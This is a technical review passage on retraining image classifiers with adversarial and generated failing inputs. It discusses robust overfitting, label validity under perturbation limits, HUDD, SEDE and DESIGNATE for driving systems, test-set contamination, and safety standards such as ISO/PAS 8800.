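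*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the example applies to real image datasets. In the standard test sets, images from different classes were too far apart for the allowed changes to make them indistinguishable. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these sets, and the paper concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic, which suggests that current training methods cause it.

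Later work has reduced the loss of accuracy, mostly by using larger networks and more training images, including synthetic images from diffusion models. The 2018 figures are therefore better evidence that the loss exists than of its current size. The label of a synthetic image is usually the class that the developer requested or a classifier's guess, so the validity of these images is also in question.

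### Robustness that declines during training

Training a network for longer than necessary usually improves its accuracy on new images, or at least does not reduce it. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images kept rising while accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each update) and then fell. The table shows the percentage of attacked test images that the networks classified correctly at the best point in training and at the end.

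| Dataset | Limit ε (of 255) | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The network had overfitted to the training images used as seeds, even though each pass brought new altered copies of them. Failure to transfer between generators does not explain the result, because training and testing used the same kind of attack. A retraining set of fixed failures offers less variety than this. Overfitting can also occur without false labels.

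Larger networks did better at their best point in training but still got worse afterwards. Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large parameters and two forms of data augmentation, cutout (which masks a patch of the image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). None of these alone beat stopping training at the right time. The only improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra photographs labelled by another classifier, which lowered the error under attack from 46.7% to 40.2%.

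Stopping early also changed the ranking of training methods. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, had an error of 42.3% under attack, slightly better than the 43.4% published for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed a clear advance. The error for TRADES rose to 50.6% when training continued. Comparisons between retraining methods can therefore depend on when each run stops. Rice and colleagues chose the best points using the test set, which slightly favours their results, but choosing them with 1,000 held-out training images worked almost as well (46.9% error against 46.7%).

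Papers on input generators tend to report accuracy once, after a fixed number of retraining passes (between 5 and 40 in the experiments described earlier). Measuring accuracy after each pass, on failures generated from seeds that the network has not trained on, would show whether the improvement had already begun to shrink.

### When a permitted change alters the digit

Searching for the highest loss can produce mislabeled training images if the limit is large enough to change what an image shows. Suppose an attack on a picture of a 3 can reach either a smudged 3 or a clear 5, and the network gives them a 90% and a 1% probability, respectively, of being a 3. The loss, −log p, is about 0.1 for the smudged 3 and 4.6 for the 5, so the attack selects the 5 and the network trains on it with the label 3. As with test generators, the problem grows as the network improves.

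Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that changes within the usual size limits on MNIST can alter the digit a person sees. Ordinary adversarial examples change a network's answer but not what a person sees. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reverse, images where a small change alters the digit but not the network's answer, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples.

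They made the images without using any network. Starting from a test digit, they took training images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and picked the one closest to the test digit. They then moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit on changes allowed. One version limited how many pixels could change. It grouped the differences between the two images into clusters and applied only enough of them to create the new digit. Two other versions could change every pixel, by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range in one and 0.4 in the other. Each version produced 100 images, and one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

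Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original.

- Of 100 unaltered digits, all the assessors agreed on 98, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.
- With few pixels changed, 55 of the 100 images became a different digit. The successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.
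- With every pixel free to change by up to 0.3, 21 of the 100 automatic images became a different digit, and 26% of the handmade ones.
- At a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37 of 100 and 88%.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several networks on the successful automatic images, including an ordinary network, one trained with PGD at a limit of 0.3, and ABS and Binary-ABS, two others designed to be robust. They compared each network's answers with the new digit that people saw. These four networks all scored 99% on unaltered digits.

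| Network | Agrees with people: few pixels changed | Agrees with people: limit 0.3 | Agrees with people: limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 33 | 51 |
| PGD-trained | 56 | 0 | 16 |
| ABS | 58 | 14 | 18 |
| Binary-ABS | 47 | 0 | 8 |

The 0.3 column covers only 21 images, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven correct answers. The PGD-trained network was not trained on the other two kinds of change, so only its 0% is a failure within the limit it was trained for. But the ordinary network did best in every column, and a second experiment suggests this was probably not chance. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at limits from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even networks trained at limits below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

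They also tested a network that was proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of MNIST's test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images made at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when the change has made that label wrong.

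A size limit cannot guarantee validity because it measures how much the pixels change, not whether the image still shows the same thing. At a limit of 0.4, an attacker can draw a new stroke at 40% brightness on a black background and fade an old stroke to 60%, which may be enough to turn one digit into another. Random noise of the same size would leave the digit easy to read. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes of equal size to a photograph of a goldfinch. One adds noise that a viewer cannot see, and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple.

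Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a given image into another class. If the limit on the size of changes in training is above ε*, the permitted changes include one that alters the image's true class, and training pushes the network to keep the old label. If the limit is below ε*, the network may still fail on larger changes that leave the class intact, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. No single limit avoids both errors, because ε* differs between images and between directions of change. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because a program could use it to label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

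The robust networks still scored 99% on clean digits. This fits the theory of mixed data, because few of MNIST's centred, tidy digits resemble the altered ones. Such a network can rely on a crude feature like the number of bright pixels. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this feature predicts the digit 8 quite well within MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with whether a digit is an 8. Clean accuracy can therefore stay high after retraining on inputs whose true label has changed, and only human labels on the altered images would show the damage.

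Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the networks agree with people more often, but networks trained at large limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

The problem is smaller at the usual limit for small photographs, which is eight brightness steps. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25 steps reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16 steps made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain. Test generators often allow much larger changes, as DeepHunter does.

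### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Part of the loss in clean accuracy can come from batch normalisation, since averages taken over a mixture of clean and adversarial images may suit neither kind. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, tested this idea with AdvProp, which trains on a clean batch and an adversarial copy of it and adds the two losses. The network has separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shares all its other weights between them. After training, the researchers discard the normalisation layers for adversarial images.

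The AdvProp experiments used ImageNet and PGD changes of at most four brightness steps, small enough that nearly all labels stayed correct. The table compares accuracy on ordinary images after normal training, after training on the same mixture as AdvProp but with shared normalisation layers, and after AdvProp. EfficientNet-B7 was the most accurate ImageNet network at the time among those trained without extra data.

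| Network | Normal training | Mixture, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.2 |

Separate normalisation layers turned a loss into a gain on the ResNets, but EfficientNet-B7 already gained from the mixture with shared layers. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the network's larger capacity and to their weaker attack, since earlier studies that reported losses had used changes of up to 16 steps. They also ran clean images through the layers meant for adversarial ones, which lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on the smallest EfficientNet and 1.9 on B7. The rest of the network was the same, so the drop shows how much the normalisation statistics matter by themselves. The gains on clean images may be slightly overstated, because Xie and colleagues chose the attack strength for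 each network by its accuracy on the same images, though for B7 the choice changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The gains also carried over to ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that are hard for networks to classify. EfficientNet-B7 scored 37.7% after normal training, 40.4% after training on the mixture with shared layers and 44.7% with AdvProp. Few generator papers report this kind of transfer to naturally occurring hard inputs. The gain depended on the size of the network, and the smaller EfficientNet-B3 improved by only 0.1 points.

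AdvProp needs five attack steps and two training passes per batch, or about seven times the computation of normal training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp to 15 epochs, which take about as much computation as 105 epochs of normal training, severely reduced its accuracy, to 66.8%.

A developer who retrains on generated failures knows which images the generator made, so it would be easy to add separate normalisation layers for them. These might keep the statistics of very bright, dark or noisy failures from affecting how the network normalises ordinary images. They would not remove the effect of false labels, because the shared weights would still learn from those labels. If a retrained network loses clean accuracy with shared normalisation layers but not with separate ones, normalisation probably caused the loss.

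### From one distortion to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested whether training on one distortion helps with others. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would score about 6%. They trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on photographs with one kind of distortion, such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. For comparison, people classified distorted photographs shown for 200 milliseconds, in a total of 82,880 trials.

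Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on, usually by a large margin. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and lowered accuracy in others. The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

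More variety in the training data did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight conditions each, leaving out only salt-and-pepper noise for one and only uniform noise for the other. Both networks reached high accuracy on the conditions they had trained on, but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The distortions do not make the labels false, since a noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so valid training images can produce a repair as narrow as the ones between DeepHunter and PGD.

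Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that such training tends to help when the altered training images resemble the corrupted test images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple image operations, then tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and synthetic weather. None of the corruptions was among the nine operations, but some operations produced similar images. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like motion blur. Training with these geometric operations reduced errors on motion-blurred images, but training with colour changes did not.

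To measure similarity, they used the last hidden layer h of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation. They described each operation t by the average change it causes in that layer:

f(t) = average over images x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

The distance between a training recipe and a corruption is the gap between the corruption's average f and the nearest f among 100,000 alterations sampled from the recipe. Networks tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when this distance was smaller. The rank correlation between distance and error across recipes was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the measure does not capture it well.

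Mintun and colleagues then built a new set of corruptions deliberately unlike the benchmark's. Training methods that had done well on the benchmark did much worse on this set, though some still beat ordinary training. A gain on a familiar benchmark may therefore come from its corruptions resembling the training images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruptions. This is compatible with Mintun and colleagues' result if the tests use corruptions similar to the training alterations.

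How similar two kinds of corruption look to a person is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other. The two kinds of noise in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment looked alike to people but were not interchangeable for the network. Mintun and colleagues call their distance measure perceptual, but it measures how a network responds. Before retraining, a developer could compute this distance between two generators to predict whether failures from one will help with the other's. This would take little compute, but it would not check the labels.

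The distance is measured to the nearest training alteration, not the average one, because even rare examples can be enough to make a network robust to an alteration. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise (random extreme pixels) with motion blur in the training data, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share was almost zero. A few valid failures of the right kind may therefore repair a weakness, and adding thousands more of the same kind may achieve little. If so, a retraining set with a few examples of each of many distortions should transfer better than an equally large set devoted to one distortion.

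## Retraining in driving and other safety-related systems

To build a retraining set that covers many kinds of failure, a developer has to distinguish them. Safety engineers also need to do this because standards for road vehicles call for identifying the situations in which a system could be unsafe. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) presented HUDD in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. The method groups a network's failures by probable cause and retrains the network on new images resembling each group. They developed it with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensing systems for cars, such as cameras that detect drowsy drivers.

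### Grouping failures by cause

HUDD starts with the test images that a network gets wrong. For each one, a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output and scores how much every neuron in a layer contributed to the answer. If Hₐ[i] is the rescaled score of neuron i for image a, the distance between two failures is:

d(a, b) = √( Σᵢ (Hₐ[i] − H_b[i])² )

A clustering algorithm then merges the closest failures step by step. It produced 14 to 20 groups for five of the six networks tested. An engineer who looked at five images from each group would see between 1.5% and 14% of the failures.

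For retraining, engineers collect a pool of new images. HUDD selects the images closest to each group, about 30% as many as there were test failures, and people label them if necessary. HUDD then duplicates images until all groups are the same size, adds them to the original training data, and continues training from the existing parameters.

Two comparison networks used the same number of images, drawn at random from the pool. One trained only on the images the original network misclassified, and the other on all of them, with duplicates to match HUDD's total. The table gives accuracy in percent.

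| Task | Test images | Images selected | Before | Random, failures only | Random, all | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | simulated | 1,615 | 95.95 | 95.77 | 95.80 | 96.23 |
| Eye open or closed | simulated | 160 | 88.03 | 91.65 | 92.33 | 94.41 |
| Head pose | simulated | 481 | 44.07 | 66.73 | 66.30 | 68.13 |
| Facial landmarks | simulated | 502 | 44.99 | 72.02 | 73.83 | 75.23 |
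| Traffic signs | real | 704 | 81.65 | 92.63 | 92.73 | 93.03 |
| Eyeglasses | real | 258 | 84.12 | 96.63 | 96.67 | 97.04 |

HUDD did best on every task, but it beat the better of the two random selection methods by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, while random images alone brought gains of up to 29 points. For head pose and landmarks, the pool contained two simulated faces that the networks had not seen, which probably helped all three methods.

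Fahmy and colleagues did not include a network that trained for longer on the original data. This omission appears to matter for the head-pose results. The failures-only group had an average of about 13 different images, each repeated about 55 times, yet accuracy rose by 22.66 points. Either much of that gain came from extra training or the count of 13 is wrong, because a network that misclassifies over half of its test images should have failed on far more than 13 of 481.

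HUDD also used the test set both to choose which images to add to the training data and to measure the result. No test images were themselves added, so this is milder than seed leakage. But the selection targeted the same weaknesses that the test measured, which could account for some of HUDD's small lead.

### Labels and realism in simulated images

A simulator draws each image from a list of parameters, such as the angle of a head or the position of a car. The same parameters determine the label, so nobody has to label the image by hand or assume that an alteration left its class unchanged. But the rule that turns parameters into labels may not fit every scene. IEE's gaze network had eight classes, all directions away from the centre, and the label depended on the gaze angle. An eye looking straight ahead still has an angle in the simulator, so it received one of the eight labels although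 none was right.

One of HUDD's groups consisted of such eyes, and another of closed eyes. Fahmy and colleagues recognise that retraining cannot fix a missing class. However, HUDD automatically selects new images for every group, so it would add more of these invalid images to the training data unless an engineer intervened.

The other weakness is that simulated faces can be too regular, and a network may learn details of the rendering that no camera would record. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022), a head-pose network trained on both simulated and real images scored 87% on simulated test images and 52% on real ones. A landmark network did better on real images, scoring 80% on them and 43% on simulated ones. Accuracy in a simulator can therefore be much higher or lower than accuracy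 on the road.

### From real failures to simulator settings

That 2022 study introduced SEDE, which starts from groups of real photographs that a network gets wrong. For each group, it searches for simulator settings that produce images with similar patterns of neuron relevance, then for similar images that the network gets right. A rule-learning program compares the two sets and describes the failure in terms of the settings, for example a head turned by more than 60 degrees with light from an angle above 45 degrees. Engineers can read the rule, estimate how often the situation arises, and generate more images of it.

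The search produced usable images for 26 of 31 groups. It may have failed for one of the others because the simulator could not draw jewellery. In 25 of the 26, the network was significantly less accurate on simulated images that fitted the rule than on random ones.

Fahmy and colleagues retrained three networks, adding 50 images for each group. They kept all the real training photographs but only 5% of the original simulated images, so that simulated images would not dominate. One comparison network received the same number of random simulated images, and another received images that HUDD had selected from a random pool. They ran all the tests on real photographs.

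| Task and simulator | Images added | Before | Random images | HUDD's selection | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks, simpler simulator | 450 | 80.06 | 77.41 | 79.94 | 86.14 |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 350 | 51.65 | 44.33 | 45.80 | 56.15 |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 500 | 51.03 | 55.57 | 60.65 | 69.68 |

This is good evidence that the choice of simulated images matters, because the three methods added the same number of images. It is less clear why random images from the simpler simulator lowered accuracy. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that random settings rarely produced difficult cases, so easy ones were over-represented. But the retraining recipe had also discarded most of the original data. For the first head-pose network, it cut the training set from about 22,000 images to 1,900. Retraining a network on the reduced set without any added images would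 have shown how much this cut lowered accuracy.

The gains also come from narrow tests. For head pose, one person supplied the real training photographs and another supplied all 500 test photographs. The groups came from failures on those 500 photographs. For each method, the researchers trained three networks and kept the one with the best test accuracy. The 18.65-point gain therefore shows that simulated images designed around a network's failures on one person's photographs can help with photographs of that person, but not how the network would do with other drivers.

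### Making simulated scenes look real

Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, used a GAN to narrow the gap between simulated and real images. Their networks perform semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. One network processes street scenes from Cityscapes, a collection of photographs from European cities. The other, from a project with the European Space Agency, identifies rocks, sand and bedrock in images of Mars.

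Their tool, DESIGNATE, changes the position and direction of a simulated car. The simulator produces a map of the scene with the class of every pixel, and the GAN, trained on the same photographs as the network, turns the map into a realistic picture. The map is also the label. For street scenes, the search looks for pictures on which the network finds cars badly, as measured by intersection over union (IoU):

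IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of car pixels the network finds, FP the number it wrongly marks as car, and FN the number it misses. A perfect result is 1. The search also favours pictures that differ from those it has already found.

The GAN can make the label false by leaving out a car that is on the map. To catch this, the researchers compared the network's scores on the plain simulator image and its realistic version. They expected a network trained on photographs to do better on the realistic version, so they discarded that version if its score was more than 0.1 lower. This check is weak because it relies on the network being tested. It may discard a realistic image that exposes a genuine fault. It can also keep an image with a missing car if the network missed that car in the simulator image too.

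They retrained each network on its original data plus up to 900 generated images and tested it on real images (500 street photographs and 966 Mars images). They repeated each experiment ten times. The Mars scores are averages over all classes in an image.

| Added to the training data | Streets: median IoU | Streets: mean IoU | Mars: median IoU | Mars: mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no retraining | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
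| Nothing, 100 more passes | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Random scenes with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DeepJanus, simulator images | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Including longer training in the comparison isolates the effect of the added images. On street scenes, longer training accounts for 0.03 of the 0.11 gain in mean IoU. Random scenes did no better on average than longer training, so the search also contributes to the gain. DESIGNATE helped most where the original network was weakest. It raised the score at the fifth percentile of street photographs from 0 to 0.34, while every alternative left it at 0.

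On the Mars data, the median improved, but the network did worse on the images it had handled best, with the 75th percentile falling from 0.77 to 0.69. Longer training without the added images lowered it even more, to 0.63, so the added images probably did not cause the fall.

The evidence that the GAN itself helps is mixed. Removing it from DESIGNATE lowered the mean by 0.06 on both tasks, and on Mars, where the simulator was crude, the network retrained without it was slightly worse than the original. Adding it to DeepJanus made almost no difference. DeepJanus searches for scenes at the edge of failure. These often contained distant cars, which Attaoui and colleagues found the GAN tended to erase. Plain simulator images still improved results on real streets, so realism seems to help but is not always necessary.

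They also tested TACTIC, a tool that uses a GAN to change the weather in photographs. Its images of rain and daytime snow contained no visible cars, so the labels marked cars that were no longer there. Retraining on TACTIC's images gave a mean of 0.74, the same as longer training, even though its seeds came from the photographs used for testing. The invalid images seem to have done no measurable harm, but it is unclear how many were in the retraining set. Rain and daytime snow should have made up two fifths of TACTIC's images, with IoU scores no higher than 0.36, but in the published distribution only 5% of the images scored below 0.69.

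When these studies trained on real images, they took their real test images from the same collections. They show that simulated images can improve accuracy on real ones, but not whether the gain would hold in another city or with another camera. The gains also depended on choosing scenes that were difficult for the network.

### Why a repaired failure is no longer evidence

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it detects all n pedestrians is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is just under 5%, so a developer who sees 300 detections and no misses can rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

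Suppose that the detector misses 12 of the 300, the developer retrains it on those 12 images, and it then finds all 300. The formula would again rule out a miss rate of 1%. But the detector may have only memorised the 12 images and may still miss 4% of other pedestrians. If so, the chance that it would find all of a fresh set of 300 is about five in a million. The formula is valid only if the test images had no influence on the network.

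A test set can influence a network indirectly. HUDD used test failures to guide the selection of new images, and SEDE also used the test set to choose which of three networks to keep. Using test accuracy to decide when to stop training also lets the test set influence the network. A test set becomes somewhat less useful each time a developer uses its results to change the network.

Old failures remain useful as regression tests, which check that a fault has not come back. If the retrained network still fails on them, the repair did not work, but passing them is little evidence that it handles other inputs correctly. Generated failures also cannot be used to estimate how often a network will fail in use, because the generator searches for failures instead of sampling ordinary traffic.

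### Standards for data and verification

IEE's products must comply with ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. According to Fahmy and colleagues, engineers can set an accuracy target under ISO/PAS 21448, but meeting it is not sufficient because they remain responsible for hazardous situations missing from the test set. Adding generated failures to the training data does not add those situations to the test set.

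ISO/PAS 8800 adapts these standards to machine learning. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 dataset lifecycle, which runs from requirements through design, safety analysis, verification and validation to maintenance. Each safety requirement for the AI system must be linked to the matching data requirement, and vice versa. A rule found by SEDE could become a new requirement in this process, for instance that the data must include heads turned beyond 60 degrees in side light. It would make sense to apply this requirement to both the training and test data, with different people in each.

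*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example data requirement, that the real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames, and describes how reviewers check that this requirement traces back to one for the system. It also reports that ISO/PAS 8800 defines verification as confirming, through objective evidence, that specified requirements have been met. Retraining can change every parameter, so evidence collected beforehand describes a different network, and the verification tests should be run again. Checking only the repaired failures would be dangerous, because retraining can also damage the network, as when VGG-16 fell to chance accuracy after retraining on DeepHunter's images.

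*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. It argues that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. Without that step, it is hard to tell whether an eight-point gain in median IoU would mean fewer collisions.

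*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides assurance into six stages. The data management stage has separate activities for setting data requirements, generating data and validating it. Developers test the model during the stage in which they create it, and verification is a separate, later stage. A team that follows this order should validate generated failing inputs before retraining, and verify the retrained model again before deploying it.

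### A procedure for a pedestrian detector

As an invented example, a team has 40,000 labelled photographs from 400 drives, 100 from each. It wants to repair a detector that misses pedestrians in fog. Before generating anything, the team divides the drives into four parts:

- 280 drives for training.
- 40 drives to supply seeds.
- 20 drives for tuning, which includes deciding when to stop training.
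- 60 drives for verification, which nobody uses until the end.

Splitting by drive matters because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put almost the same picture in both training and verification.

The team then adds synthetic fog to the photographs from the 40 seed drives. It counts a failure when the detector misses a pedestrian it found in the clear photograph, or draws a box where there is nobody. It accepts at most five failures per photograph, so that a few photographs don't dominate, and collects 2,000 in total.

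Two people then mark the pedestrians in each foggy picture without seeing the inherited boxes. At ten seconds per picture, this takes about 11 hours in total. Using Ghobari and colleagues' check, which asks people only about doubtful cases, could reduce the time. The team keeps the 1,500 failures on which both people agree with the inherited boxes.

If fog completely hides a pedestrian in any of the other 500 pictures, that picture should not enter the training data, because training on the pedestrian's box would teach the detector to find people in blank fog. But a person could be standing there, and dropping the picture without a record would make the system look safer than it is. The team should therefore record it for the safety analysis, which may lead to a radar sensor or a lower speed limit in fog.

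The team retrains the detector on the 28,000 original training photographs plus the 1,500 screened failures. For comparison, it trains other copies for the same number of passes:

- One without added images, to measure the effect of longer training.
- One with 1,500 unaltered photographs from the seed drives, to measure the effect of more data. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' experiment lacked this control.
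- One with 1,500 failures chosen at random from the unscreened 2,000, to find out whether the screening was worth its cost.

It repeats each run from several random starts and uses only the tuning drives to choose between settings. Before opening the verification data, it writes down the results it will accept, such as a rise of no more than 0.2 points in the miss rate on clear photographs.

In the first of three verification steps, the team measures misses and false boxes on the 6,000 unaltered photographs from the reserved drives, with separate figures for children, distant pedestrians and night scenes.

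Next, it applies a different generator to the same reserved photographs, perhaps a GAN that changes the weather. It runs this generator on each network with the same time limit and compares how many failures people accept as valid. Testing every network on the original network's failures would favour the other networks.

Finally, the team tests the detectors on photographs from new drives in real fog, preferably in places that do not appear in the existing data. This is the most expensive part. To rule out a miss rate of 0.1% or higher with 95% confidence, a detector would have to find about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss, and a pedestrian who appears in 30 consecutive frames counts as roughly one. A smaller collection could still show whether the retrained detector does better than the three comparison copies.

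If retraining on the screened failures reduces misses in synthetic fog but not in real fog, the detector has probably learned features specific to the program's fog. If the copy trained on unaltered photographs does equally well in real fog, the team can skip the generator and label more photographs. If the detector fails verification and the team uses those failures to improve it, the 60 reserved drives become development data, and the team needs new drives to verify the next version.
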